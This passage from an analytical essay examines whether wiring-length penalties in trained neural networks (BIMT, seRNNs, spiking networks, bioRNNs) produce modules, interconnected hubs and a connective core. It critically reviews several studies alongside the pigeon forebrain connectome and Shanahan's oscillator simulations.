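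Without swaps, R's weights would have to grow while P's shrink. For simplicity, assume that both neurons pass on whatever they receive, so a neuron's contribution to the output is its input weight times its output weight. If R's two weights each grow to 0.1, R contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of the required output. P's weights can then each shrink by about half a percent, which lowers the wiring cost by 0.04, but R's new connections add 0.2.

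| Each of R's weights | Share of the job done by R | Cost of P | Cost of R | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.96 | 0.2 | 8.16 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7.75 | 0.5 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6.93 | 1 | 7.93 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total must rise at first, and it doesn't fall below its starting value until each of R's weights has reached about 0.47. Gradient descent only makes changes that lower the total, so P keeps its role. Swapping P and R puts P at the right end and R at the left end, which reduces the cost from 8 to 2 in one step.

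The program makes some swaps that lengthen one neuron's connections. If R had two connections of length 1, each with a weight of 0.5, its wiring cost would be 1. The swap would stretch those connections to length 4 and raise R's wiring cost to 4, but P's would still fall by 6, so the total would fall from 9 to 6.

This also matters for the seRNN, because its units never swap. Some of the long connections in a trained seRNN may be left over from the random starting weights. Aslan and Nitschke found a few long connections even under their strongest penalty, and it is hard to say whether the task needed them. Any hubs that link distant modules in an seRNN would depend on such long connections.

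A swap moves neurons but keeps their connections and weights, so it doesn't immediately change degree, clustering or modularity. It can affect these measures only later, when the length penalty acts on the new arrangement and shrinks different weights than it would have without the swap.

### What BIMT produced

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested BIMT on eight small problems. In the table, "error" is the loss on the task, so lower is better.

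| Problem | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | error 0.0058 | error 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts | error 0.000011 | error 0.000085 |
| Nested formula | error 0.00012 | error 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Combining permutations of four objects | 100% correct | 100% correct |
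| Linear regression by a small transformer | error 0.000072 | error 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

Accuracy fell only slightly, although the error on the nested formula rose about elevenfold from a very small value. The trained networks were often very simple. Six hidden neurons were enough to separate the crescents, and the permutation network used only nine of the numbers available to represent each permutation.

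The independent formulas were y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. They share no inputs, and the trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. The nested formula was √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In the network trained on it, one hidden layer had a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum under the square root. Every path from input to output passed through this neuron, so it was as central as possible. But a single hub is not a connective core, and the formula itself creates this bottleneck, since the sum has to be computed before the root.

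Addition modulo 59 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. The network trained on this task had three parallel modules, and disabling one cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%, depending on which one was disabled. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting. The comparison seems partly wrong, because two voters who agree should still win without the third. The large drop suggests instead that each module supplies part of the evidence that the others lack.

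They also repeated this training after adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. This changed much of the final wiring, although the networks kept a similar tree-like shape. The details of the wiring therefore depend on chance, even when the task and penalty are fixed.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested what each part of the method contributes by training a network in five ways to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding either the length penalty or the swaps made the network easier to read, and adding both gave two clean parallel modules. The full method had a slightly higher test loss than training without a penalty, but a lower one than L1 alone. When they deleted the smallest weights to see how few the network needed, the length penalty did equally well with and without swaps, so the swaps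 evidently did more to make the network easier to read than to make it sparse.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark judged the modules mostly by looking at such pictures, and they present this as an advantage of the method. They drew each weight as a line whose thickness shows its size, and they acknowledge that the graphs look sparse because the eye misses the thinnest lines. They did not calculate Q or compare the networks with randomised ones. A picture can also hide modules, because a modular network looks tangled if its neurons are in a random order. L1 training does not control the order, so an L1 network may be more modular than it looks.

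The feedforward networks can't show small-world structure, however modular they are. Their connections run only between adjacent layers, so two neighbours of the same neuron are either in the same layer or two layers apart, and are never connected to each other. The graph therefore contains no triangles, which makes its clustering coefficient and σ both 0.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

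*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network, where triangles are possible. The network had 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and learned 20 tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. Part of the input specified the task. Many of the tasks share steps, so one group of neurons could serve several tasks.

The penalty in this study is a plain L1 term plus a length-weighted term for the connections between hidden neurons. Each side of the grid is about 1 long, and distance is measured along rows and columns. A weight between immediate neighbours is therefore penalised 1.05 times as much as under L1 alone, and a weight between opposite corners 2.9 times as much. This favours short connections less strongly than an seRNN does, where the distance factor alone makes the penalty on the longest connection 6.4 times that on the shortest.

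Liu, Khona and colleagues grouped neurons by function, putting together those whose activity varied by similar amounts in each task. They then tested whether the members of a group were also close together in space. They measured the share of isolated neurons (those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours on the grid) and the average size of the groups in space. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times.

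The BIMT network scored far lower on both measures than its shuffled versions, so its functional groups were compact. The L1 network and a network with no penalty scored no differently from their shuffled versions.

That contrast is less informative than it looks, because an L1 network could have compact groups only by luck. Networks can form functional groups without a cost on length, and BIMT may only have moved the neurons in each group closer together. A better control would be to rearrange a trained L1 network using only swaps. If its groups became just as compact, the length penalty would have done little to create the functional groups in BIMT.

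Only about 100 of the 400 neurons remained important after training, concentrated in the middle of the grid. For a given accuracy, BIMT needed fewer active neurons and less wire than L1. This advantage disappeared when Liu, Khona and colleagues placed the neurons in a line instead of on a grid, although the groups were again compact.

A network can solve the 20 tasks using only connections from each hidden neuron to itself, so the hidden neurons do not need to communicate with each other, through hubs or otherwise. Liu, Khona and colleagues therefore also trained a network on 84 harder tasks that require neurons to interact. It too developed compact functional groups, with about the same balance of accuracy and sparsity as L1 regularization.

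In the 20-task network, connection strength fell quickly with distance but rose to a second peak at a distance of about 0.6. Liu, Khona and colleagues tentatively attribute this peak to connections between modules. Because the network could swap neurons, these long connections are less likely to be leftovers than those in an seRNN. They might converge on a few connector hubs or be spread evenly over many neurons. A plot of strength against distance can't distinguish these cases, and *Growing Brains* doesn't report the degrees, participation coefficients or rich-club coefficients that could.

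### A test with numbers

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT makes it easier to find circuits, the small parts of a network that do particular jobs. Nainani trained five feedforward networks to recognise handwritten digits, then searched each one for the neurons that detect closed circles.

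The search uses pairs of digits such as 3 and 8, which differ mainly in whether their loops are closed. The program runs the network on an 8 and records every neuron's activity. It then runs the network on a 3, replaces one neuron's activity with the recorded value, and checks whether the output moves towards the output for an 8. The neurons that bring the output closest to that for an 8 form the circuit. A second search uses pairs such as 4 and 9 to look for neurons that detect straight lines.

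| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Search time, circles | Sparsity of circuit, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| L1 with length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |

The output gap is the difference between the circuit's output and the whole network's, so a small gap means that the circuit is a faithful substitute. BIMT has the best figure in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves circuit discovery. But L1 alone accounts for most of the improvement over a network with no penalty. For lines, the difference between BIMT and L1 is 0.05, well within the margins of error of about 0.3. BIMT shortened the search for circles by less than 2% compared with no penalty, while the swaps increased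 training memory by about half.

The margins of error are also too narrow. They come from drawing different samples of images and leave out the variation between training runs, because Nainani trained only one network of each kind. The table gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. When the penalty ignores length, a swap only relabels neurons, so L1 should do about equally well with and without swaps. But the gap was 0.39 lower with swaps for circles and 0.31 higher for lines. BIMT's lead of 1.07 over L1 for circles is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with more networks.

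Even a reliable lead would be weak evidence of modules, because a network without modules can still contain small, faithful circuits. Nainani notes that sparse networks yield sparse circuits.

### When distance sets the delay

A longer connection also takes longer to carry a signal. A wiring cost penalizes any extra length, but a delay can be too short as well as too long. Suppose a neuron should respond when one sound comes 30 milliseconds before another, and that it fires only if both signals reach it together. The signal from the earlier sound then has to travel for 30 milliseconds longer, so the task requires a long connection that a wiring cost would shorten. Barn owls locate sounds with the help of delays tuned in this way.

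Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) built recurrent spiking networks on this principle in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*. Each of the 128 hidden neurons has a position in a plane, and the delay between two neurons equals the distance between them. For every connection, the training program calculates whether a longer or a shorter delay would reduce the network's errors. It pushes the two neurons apart if the delay should be longer and pulls them together if it should be shorter. Each neuron moves according to the sum of these pushes and pulls.

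Setting delays through neurons' positions is more restrictive than learning every delay separately. A table of delays for 128 neurons has 16,384 entries, but their positions need only 256 coordinates, and moving a neuron to correct one delay changes all its others. Even so, the networks recognised spoken digits about as well as networks with unrestricted delays.

Mészáros and colleagues argue that the units of an seRNN would probably all gather at the centre if they could move freely. Training an seRNN only penalises distance, so the penalty is lowest when every unit is in the same place, where modularity saves no wire. The spiking neurons stay apart because the delays that come with distance are useful. BIMT avoids the collapse by having neurons swap places within a fixed set of positions. In a brain, neurons take up space, so they can't collapse to one point whatever the delays are.

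Mészáros and colleagues compared three kinds of network: one with unrestricted delays and an L1 penalty, one with learned positions and an L1 penalty, and one with learned positions and a length-weighted penalty. The penalties acted only on the weights, so they did not move neurons to shorten the wiring. In the networks with learned positions, neurons with similar inputs still ended up near each other. The researchers could accurately predict a neuron's position from its input weights, and groups of similar sound frequencies projected to their own regions of the plane.

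With the length-weighted penalty, modularity rose steadily as the penalty grew stronger. In the other two kinds of network, it rose less and peaked earlier. This is evidence for premise 1 with respect to modules, because the penalty included distance but not communicability. Shakiba and colleagues had found no such effect of distance alone, but their penalty may have been too strong for the networks to learn. At the highest penalty strength, the comparison isn't a fair one, because the networks without a length cost had stopped using their recurrent connections. Removing all of those connections didn't change accuracy.

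The results for small-world structure are less favourable. Clustering rose in all three kinds of network, but the length-weighted penalty raised it less than plain L1 did. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks were not small worlds, because their paths became much shorter than those of shuffled networks instead of staying about the same length. They suspect that the hidden neurons had split into several populations that worked separately. Such a split can lower the average path length if the calculation leaves out pairs of neurons with no route between them, though otherwise it ought to raise it. High clustering and short paths would give these networks a σ above 1, so they would count as small worlds under the usual rule.

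Mészáros and colleagues do describe some networks as small worlds. They trained these networks without any penalty, then pruned up to 30% of the connections, starting with the longest. Clustering and modularity rose while path length hardly changed. This is weak evidence, since at least 70% of the connections remained, and almost any graph that dense has short paths. Removing the longest connections between points in a plane also raises Q for purely geometric reasons, as the ring of 100 nodes illustrated.

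### Separate modules and unmeasured hubs

BIMT and the spiking networks provide reasonable evidence that a cost on length brings neurons with related functions together. The evidence that this cost creates modules, rather than arranging them in space, is mainly the rise in modularity that Mészáros and colleagues measured.

None of these studies measured hubs. BIMT scores each neuron by a weighted version of its degree, but Liu, Gan and Tegmark used these scores only to choose which neurons to swap. Comparing the spread of the scores in BIMT and L1 networks would be an easy way to test whether a length cost concentrates connections on a few neurons.

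A test for a rich club would again need a null model that preserves distance. A neuron with partners all over the grid uses the least wire when it sits near the middle, so swaps would tend to gather the strongest neurons there.

There is also reason to expect few connector hubs in most of these networks. When a task falls into separate parts, links between the modules don't help, and a penalty on length removes them. Jacobs and Jordan's recurrent subsystems became independent, and several of the BIMT networks split into parallel modules that met only at the output, if at all. A connective core could be useful only where modules have to exchange information, so the network trained on the 84 harder tasks is the best place to look for one.

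## Whether interconnected hubs appear in trained spatial networks

Premise 2 of the argument is that penalising connection length gives trained networks interconnected hubs. To establish it, researchers would have to show that a few units have far more connections than the rest, that these units link several modules, and that they connect to each other more densely than they would in randomised networks with the same degrees and connection lengths. They would also need to compare these networks with ones trained on the same task without the penalty, because a task can create a hub by itself, as the nested formula did in one of the BIMT networks.

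Brain researchers already use null models that account for distance. In *Cortical similarity networks in the rat brain*, the rich-club coefficient among the ten strongest hubs was 0.95, compared with a median of 0.45 in 10,000 distance-corrected random networks. The links in that study represent how similar two regions are, not nerve fibres, but the same test would work on trained weights.

A simpler check is to measure the length of the links between hubs. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) reports that long connections tend to link the rich-club regions of the human brain, so proximity cannot explain most of these links. On the 5 × 5 × 4 grid described earlier, every link in the apparent rich club joined neighbours.

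The choice of null model also affects which hubs count as connectors. With the standard null model, the human brain divides into compact modules, so hubs at opposite ends of a long connection are unlikely to share one. A null model that corrects for distance gives more extended modules, and more of the rich-club hubs fall in the same module. Links between those hubs are then within-module links, which lowers the hubs' participation coefficients.

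### The 2023 press statement

In a 2023 press statement announcing the seRNN study, the University of Cambridge reported that "the artificial systems started to develop hubs" to get around the physical constraints. It described hubs as highly connected nodes that act as conduits for information. The statement includes no hub count or comparison with other networks.

The abstract of *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* does not mention hubs. It reports modularity and small-worldness, but a network can have both without having hubs. The ring of 100 nodes scored high on both, although every node in it had exactly four connections.

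Calling the hubs "conduits" also implies that signals between other units pass through them. Supporting this would require measuring the hubs' betweenness or participation, or silencing them and testing whether accuracy falls more than when other units are silenced.

In the same statement, Duncan Astle, a co-author of the study, attributes the results to a simple constraint, that distant nodes are harder to wire together, which he says "forces" artificial systems to produce some quite complicated characteristics. But any hubs in an seRNN could come from the penalty's communicability factor instead of its distance factor, as in the nine-node example. Sheeran and colleagues trained networks for *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, some with only one of the two factors, so the degrees in these networks could be compared directly.

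### Three classes of network and one memory task

Beyh and colleagues provide more direct evidence in an August 2026 preprint, because they measured hubs. They trained three classes of networks, with 100 networks per class and 100 units per network. In the vanilla networks, every unit receives the stimulus and contributes to the response. In the masked networks, the stimulus enters only through 14 units that represent visual cortex, and the response comes only from 27 units that represent the default mode network, a group of regions in association cortex. The third class, the bioRNN, has the same restrictions and adds a geometry term to the penalty.

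Corresponding runs in the three classes use the same random starting conditions and trial sequences, so any systematic difference between masked networks and bioRNNs comes from the geometry term. This comparison is cleaner than those in most studies of seRNNs.

In the matching task described earlier, each stimulus lasts 500 milliseconds, or 10 time steps, and each delay lasts 1,000 milliseconds. The network must respond while the matching stimulus is present. Beyh and colleagues give chance accuracy as 33%.

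| Class | Final accuracy | Epochs until accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.0% ± 1.5 | 4,019 ± 615 |
| Masked | 74.3% ± 6.3 | 21,150 ± 8,348 |
| bioRNN | 75.9% ± 10.2 | 11,729 ± 4,834 |

The geometry term cut the masked design's training time by almost half, measured in epochs (rounds of training, each on a new batch of trials), and made little difference to its accuracy. Beyh and colleagues call this a learning advantage, which is fair for networks with restricted inputs and outputs. But the vanilla networks learned fastest and performed best, so the task doesn't require spatial structure.

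Beyh and colleagues were mainly interested in brain activity. They extracted the five main patterns of activity in each network and calculated how much of the variation in brain scans from 100 people doing a different memory task these patterns explained. The bioRNNs' patterns did 5.5 standard deviations better than random sets of five patterns, while those from the other two classes did no better than random.

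Beyh and colleagues also trained 1,000 bioRNNs on 200 rotated versions of the cortical map to test whether the real positions of the regions mattered. Rotation keeps the map smooth but assigns the wrong positions to the regions. These networks still beat the random patterns by 3.4 standard deviations, so much of the match came from smoothness. However, none of the 200 rotated maps did as well as the real one. Beyh and colleagues used these networks to study activity. Measuring hubs in them would show whether the hubs depend on the real layout of cortex.

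### What the geometry term rewards

The penalty on the bioRNN's recurrent weights is

penalty = λ · [ 1 − r(W, S) + R(W) ], with S_ij = 1 − d_ij / d̄

where d̄ is the average distance between two regions, so S is positive for pairs that are closer than average and negative for pairs that are farther apart. R(W) is an ordinary penalty that grows with the squares of the weights and is the same in all three classes. The number r is the correlation between the weights and S over all pairs of units. It reaches 1 when weights fall in a straight line as distance grows.

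Because a correlation ignores scale, doubling every weight doubles the wiring cost but leaves r unchanged. The geometry term therefore does not penalize the total amount of wire. With λ at 0.002, the term can add at most 0.004 to the loss, and losing the spatial pattern altogether, from r = 1 to r = 0, adds only 0.002. Beyh and colleagues write that long connections emerged despite the high costs that geometry imposes. Whether 0.002 is high depends on how much the network could reduce its task loss by departing from the pattern.

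The sign of the weights causes a more serious problem. As Beyh and colleagues write the formula, r uses the weights with their signs, so a strong inhibitory connection counts as a very low weight, which is what the term favours at long distances. Suppose a network has three connections, with lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the average. Two sets of weights satisfy the geometry term perfectly:

| | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Length 1.5 | r | Wiring cost | Sum of squares |
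|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| Second set | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The second set has the smaller sum of squares, so its full penalty is lower, even though its longest connection is as strong as its shortest. On the 3 × 3 grid from the discussion of saving wire, the average distance is 1.64. Weights equal to S would be 0.39 between neighbours and −0.73 between opposite corners, so the longest connections would be the strongest in magnitude.

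Beyh and colleagues instead describe the effect as strong coupling between nearby regions and weak coupling between distant ones, which fits if most of the weights are positive. The difference matters because their hub analysis ignores signs, so it would treat a long inhibitory connection as a strong link even though the penalty itself may have produced it. Counting long excitatory and long inhibitory connections separately would show which description is correct.

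### Three phases of training

Beyh and colleagues divided the training of the bioRNNs into three phases by eye. In the first, the weights quickly came to resemble the geometry, while accuracy stayed at 0% and the networks predicted brain activity no better than chance. Accuracy can be below the 33% chance level because a network that never responds gets every trial wrong. In the second phase, the match with brain activity rose steeply, mostly before accuracy did. In the third, accuracy climbed, and the resemblance to the geometry fell to an intermediate level.

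The networks reached a similarity of about 0.25 (where 1 is a perfect match) twice during training. The first time, they predicted brain activity poorly, at 1.5 standard deviations above random. The second time, later in training, they predicted it well, at 6.3. Beyh and colleagues conclude that geometry limits the possible dynamics and the task determines which of them appear.

They compare this order to brain development, in which hubs and rich-club connections form early and are later refined. The geometry may come first simply because it is the easier part of the loss to reduce. The starting weights lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and because the correlation ignores scale, tiny changes are enough to align them with the geometry. Learning the task probably requires much larger changes.

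### The evidence for hubs in the bioRNN

The hub analysis covers the third phase and only the 59 units that neither receive the stimulus nor drive the response. Beyh and colleagues left out the other 41 because the restrictions on input and output impose their own structure. Among the 59 units, they kept the 20% of possible connections with the largest absolute weights, or about 684 of 3,422.

| Measure | Change during the third phase |
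|---|---|
| Mean degree of the top 20% of units | rose, then levelled off |
| Normalised rich-club coefficient | rose early, before accuracy, then levelled off |
| Mean clustering coefficient | rose throughout |
| Mean participation coefficient | fell at first, then rose |
| Mean length of the strongest 20% of connections | rose sharply just before the networks learned the task |

The first row is fairly good evidence that degrees became more unequal. The number of connections is fixed, so the average unit always has a degree of about 23, counting incoming and outgoing connections. If the top units gained connections, others must have lost them. But even in a random network of this size and density, the top 20% of units would have a mean degree of about 29, so the top units in the trained networks only count as hubs if their mean degree is clearly above that.

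To test for a rich club, Beyh and colleagues compared each network with 1,000 randomised versions that preserve degree but not distance. The positions of the units could therefore still explain the result, as they did on the grid.

Learning the task must have contributed something to the rich club, because the coefficient rose during the third phase as the weights came to resemble the geometry less. If geometry alone had created the rich club, the coefficient should have been highest at the start of that phase, when the resemblance was closest. Geometry could still account for part of the final value. A null model that also preserved distance would show how much, and others could retrain the networks and run this test because Beyh and colleagues have published their code. The rich club could also be a by-product of modules and unequal degrees, as Rubinov found for the mouse and the fly.

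The participation result doesn't show that the hubs are connector hubs. It is an average over all 59 units, so it could rise because units with few connections spread them more widely while the hubs stayed provincial. The average can also rise if the algorithm divides the same network into more modules, because a unit with connections spread evenly over two modules has a coefficient of 0.5, while one with connections spread evenly over four has 0.75. Plotting each unit's participation coefficient against its degree would show whether the best-connected units link the modules.

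The rise in connection length may have an even simpler explanation. If the strongest connections were mostly short at the start of the third phase, any loosening of the spatial pattern, even a random one, would make them longer on average. Beyh and colleagues interpret the rise as the selective development of long connections that the task needs. To show this, they would have to compare the observed rise with the rise that random changes to the same weights would cause.

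They also argue that the new structure may help the networks learn, because it appears before accuracy improves. The timing is weak evidence, because a trial counts as correct only if the network responds to the match and withholds every other response. A network can therefore make a good deal of progress internally before its accuracy rises. A much better test would be to silence the hubs of a trained bioRNN and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing other units.

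### What the masked and vanilla networks add

Beyh and colleagues report that some of the same features, notably clustering and participation, also appeared in the masked networks, which have no geometry term. But the features that appeared early in training diminished substantially once these networks performed well, whereas they remained fairly stable in the bioRNNs. The geometry term therefore seems to preserve clustering and participation patterns that the task and the restricted inputs and outputs can produce without it.

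Beyh and colleagues add that the masked networks did not selectively develop long connections, but these networks could hardly have done so. The masked network's loss does not depend on where its 59 intermediate units are located, so swapping any two of them changes nothing. The lengths of the connections among them are therefore a matter of chance, and over 100 networks they should average out to the mean distance between two regions throughout training. This means the comparison cannot show whether the task rewards long connections.

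The main text describes the vanilla networks' accuracy, learning speed and brain activity, but not whether they have hubs or a rich club. One caption cites a supplementary figure for a comparison with the vanilla networks, the same figure that the text cites for the masked ones. If the vanilla networks had a rich club as strong as the bioRNN's, geometry would not be needed to explain the bioRNN's hubs. If their rich club were much weaker, the reason could be either the geometry term or the separation of inputs from outputs.

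Beyh and colleagues did not train networks that had the geometry term but received input and produced output through all their units. This fourth class would help to separate the two causes. In the bioRNN, information has to travel from visual cortex at the back of the brain to default mode regions, many of which are far away, so the network would need long connections under any penalty.

The intermediate units may not carry most of that traffic, because any recurrent unit can connect to any other, so a visual unit can drive a default mode unit directly. Only 14 × 27 = 378 connections are needed to link every input unit to every output unit. The hub analysis leaves out all of these, as well as the connections between the 59 intermediate units and the other 41. A unit that looks like a hub among the 59 may therefore be unimportant in the network as a whole, and the network's largest hubs may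 be among the units that Beyh and colleagues excluded.

The preprint gives reasonable evidence that connections became concentrated on some units and that these units were linked to each other more than their degrees predict. It doesn't establish that these units connect different modules, or that a penalty on connection length caused these patterns.

### Other networks that could show hubs

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, trained recurrent networks that would be well suited to testing premise 2. Each has 131 units at random positions on a circle, and fewer than 10% of the possible connections exist at any time. The loss includes an ordinary wiring cost, based on weight and distance. During training, the program repeatedly removes some connections and grows the same number of new ones, favoring short ones.

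Modularity and clustering rose considerably as the wiring penalty became stronger, peaked near the strength at which the networks performed best, and fell when the penalty became too strong. A network trained to recognise human activities from sensor data formed four modules, and removing different modules impaired the recognition of different activities. Without the wiring cost, no such modules appeared. This adds to the evidence for premise 1 for modules, since the penalty does not include communicability. However, the treatment also included a preference for short new connections, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

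Zhang and colleagues focused on modularity and clustering, which can't reveal hubs. Their design nevertheless avoids two problems that affect the bioRNN. A connection either exists or doesn't, so an analyst can count degrees without choosing a threshold. The units also lie on a circle, where no position is central, so no unit gains extra neighbours from a central position. Because the positions are random, some stretches of the circle will be more crowded than others, but a strong rich club would still be hard to explain by geometry.

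Other trained networks provide little evidence about whether interconnected hubs appear. In the networks of Shakiba and colleagues, assortativity was positive or negative depending on the starting weights, and it is a poor measure of a rich club. Mészáros and colleagues compared the wiring cost of their spiking networks with the lowest and highest costs possible. They found that networks with a length-weighted penalty were particularly economical, but a network can be economical with or without hubs.

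Interconnected hubs can also arise without a task. *Cortical Circuits from Scratch* (2017) describes a self-organising model of a cortical circuit in which excitatory neurons formed rich clubs very reliably. When the analysis also included inhibitory neurons, a sizeable minority of the 40 networks had no rich club based on outgoing connections or total degree, although the rich club based on incoming connections was strong. Including inhibitory neurons can therefore change the result of a rich-club test, which is another reason to analyse excitatory and inhibitory weights separately in the bioRNN. The published analysis combines them.

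### Whether small networks need hubs

Nearly all these networks have between 50 and a few hundred units, which may be too few for hubs to be useful. This is an inference that none of the studies tests.

If each unit in the seRNN's 5 × 5 × 4 grid connected only to its immediate neighbours, and a signal crossed one connection per time step, the shortest path between two units would average 4.49 steps. The longest of these paths, between opposite corners, would take 11 steps. The average is the sum of the mean distances along the three sides (1.6, 1.6 and 1.25 steps), adjusted to exclude each unit's zero distance to itself.

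A trial of the one-choice task lasts 50 steps, and the two options are visible for the last 20. A signal could therefore cross the grid without shortcuts while the options are still visible. Every unit also receives the input directly, so a cost on length has little to compete with. Such competition produced the hubs in the reconstructions of Chen and colleagues.

The conflict would be much sharper in a large network. On a 100 × 100 × 100 grid, which has a million units, the mean path between two units is 100 steps, twice the length of the entire trial, so most pairs could not exchange a signal in time without shortcuts. Aslan and Nitschke compared networks of 50 to 200 units, a range too narrow to show such a change, since the mean path on a grid of similar shape grows only about 1.6-fold over it.

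Signals in the bioRNN have little time to travel between regions, even though the network is small. Its units take about 10 steps to make most of the adjustment to a new input, and the matching stimulus is present for only 10 steps. A signal that had to pass through several regions could easily arrive too late, unless strong weights sped up the response. Long connections might develop partly for this reason. With only 100 units, though, direct connections would be a simpler solution than hubs, and the geometry term does not limit the total amount of wire they use.

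If the inference about size is right, the absence of hubs in a small network would be weak evidence against premise 2. A fair test would be to train networks of several sizes, up to many thousands of units, on a task in which distant groups must exchange information quickly. Even then, the networks might not form hubs, because a few busy long connections can also keep paths short, as they did in the lattices of Petermann and De Los Rios.

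## What hubs must do to count as a connective core

Suppose that large spatial networks did turn out to form interconnected hubs. Premise 3 says that such hubs amount to a connective core. That could mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

- Linkage: the hubs connect to one another and to every module.
- Traffic: signals between modules pass through the hubs.
- Competition: coalitions of modules compete for the hubs, and the winner influences the whole network while it shuts the others out.

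A wiring diagram can show whether hubs link the parts of a network and how much traffic they would carry if signals took the shortest routes. Shanahan's explanation of how an animal commits to one course of action at a time depends on competition, which a wiring diagram can't establish.

### The pigeon's five hubs

*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, by Shanahan and colleagues, shows how much can be concluded from anatomy alone. They divided one hemisphere of the pigeon forebrain into 52 regions and reviewed more than four decades of studies that traced nerve fibres between them. They recorded the results in a 52 × 52 matrix, with a 1 wherever an experiment had demonstrated a connection and a 0 everywhere else. The matrix has 344 connections, about 13% of those possible, but it doesn't include their strengths or show which are inhibitory.

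A search algorithm repeatedly divided the regions into two large modules, with a modularity (Q) of 0.28. The researchers then adjusted this division by hand and found five modules that had a Q of 0.30 and made more anatomical sense. The pigeon's modules are scattered through the forebrain, unlike the compact modules in humans, which fits poorly with the view that modules exist to save wiring.

Five regions of the pigeon brain had the highest betweenness and were the only ones in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. All had participation coefficients above 0.35, so Shanahan and colleagues classified them as connector hubs and proposed them as the pigeon's connective core.

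| Hub | Module | Comparable mammalian area | Connections, in and out | In the rich club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcopallium intermedium (AI) | associative | premotor | 42 | yes |
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | associative | prefrontal cortex | 37 | yes |
| Arcopallium dorsale (AD) | associative | premotor | 31 | yes |
| Area corticoidea dorsolateralis (CDL) | cortico-hippocampal | cingulate cortex | 28 | no |
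| Area parahippocampalis (APH) | cortico-hippocampal | hippocampal region | 27 | no |

These five regions are a tenth of the total, but 45% of all connections start or end at one of them. AI alone connects directly with regions in all five modules, so the hubs reach every module, as the linkage claim requires.

The links among the hubs are less complete. AI, NCL and AD all connect to one another, but APH connects only to AI, and CDL only to APH, so half of the ten possible pairs have no direct link. The rich-club analysis therefore left out APH and CDL, and the three hubs that remained in the club all belong to the same module. The test was also easy to pass, because the coefficient only had to exceed the average of 200 randomised networks, and a club of three has just six possible one-way connections.

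Shanahan and colleagues also used knotty-centrality, which multiplies the density of connections within a set of regions by the set's share of all betweenness. A set scores highly only if its members are both well connected to each other and central to the network. The highest-scoring set contained AI, NCL, AD and a fourth region, the mesopallium dorsale, with connections in both directions between every pair. They say these last two measures give their five-hub core "qualified support".

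The evidence that signals between modules pass through the hubs is more limited. Betweenness counts shortest routes, but the pigeon's forebrain has many others. For example, the mesopallium caudale, an auditory region, connects directly to three associative regions that are not hubs. If we deleted all five hubs and ignored the direction of connections, the other 47 regions would still form a single connected network. Researchers would have to record activity to find out whether signals between modules normally pass through the hubs, and this study did not do that.

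According to the review *Connectomes*, the only bird connectome available is the pigeon's, so Shanahan's argument about Betty the crow relies on the brain of a less inventive bird.

### Competition in Shanahan's simulations

Shanahan also simulated networks to see how activity behaves in modular wiring. The coupled oscillators mentioned earlier, which had no core, first appeared in a preprint, Shanahan's *Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (2009). An oscillator goes through the same cycle over and over, and its phase θ is its position in the cycle. The model has 256 oscillators in eight communities of 32. Each one connects to the other 31 in its community and to 32 chosen at random from the rest, so all have 63 connections and none is a hub. Their phases follow the rule

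dθ_i/dt = ω + (1/64) · Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i − α)

Here ω is the natural speed, the same for every oscillator, and K_ij is the strength of the connection between oscillators i and j, 0.6 within a community and 0.4 between communities. The phase lag α controls how hard connected oscillators pull each other into step. For two oscillators, the pull is proportional to the cosine of α, so it is strongest when α is 0 and vanishes when α is a quarter of a cycle.

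Shanahan ran 500 trials with different lags. At exactly a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, the oscillators hardly synchronised. When the lag was more than π/8 below π/2, all the communities tended towards full synchrony. In a narrow range about 0.1 below π/2, where roughly a tenth of the maximum pull remains, some communities synchronised while others fell out of step, and the membership of the synchronised group kept changing. In one run, a community was in step with five others at time 290. By time 320, three of these had dropped out and the two excluded communities had joined.

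Shanahan measured the variety of these coalitions by calculating their entropy as a share of the maximum. Eight communities can form 256 coalitions, counting the empty one. The run's entropy was 0.63 of the maximum, the same as if each of about 34 coalitions were equally likely.

Whether coalitions formed depended on the lag rather than the wiring, which was of the same kind in every trial. The model produced shifting, competing coalitions in a network without hubs. But it does not produce a workspace, because the oscillators carry no messages and a synchronised group broadcasts nothing to the others.

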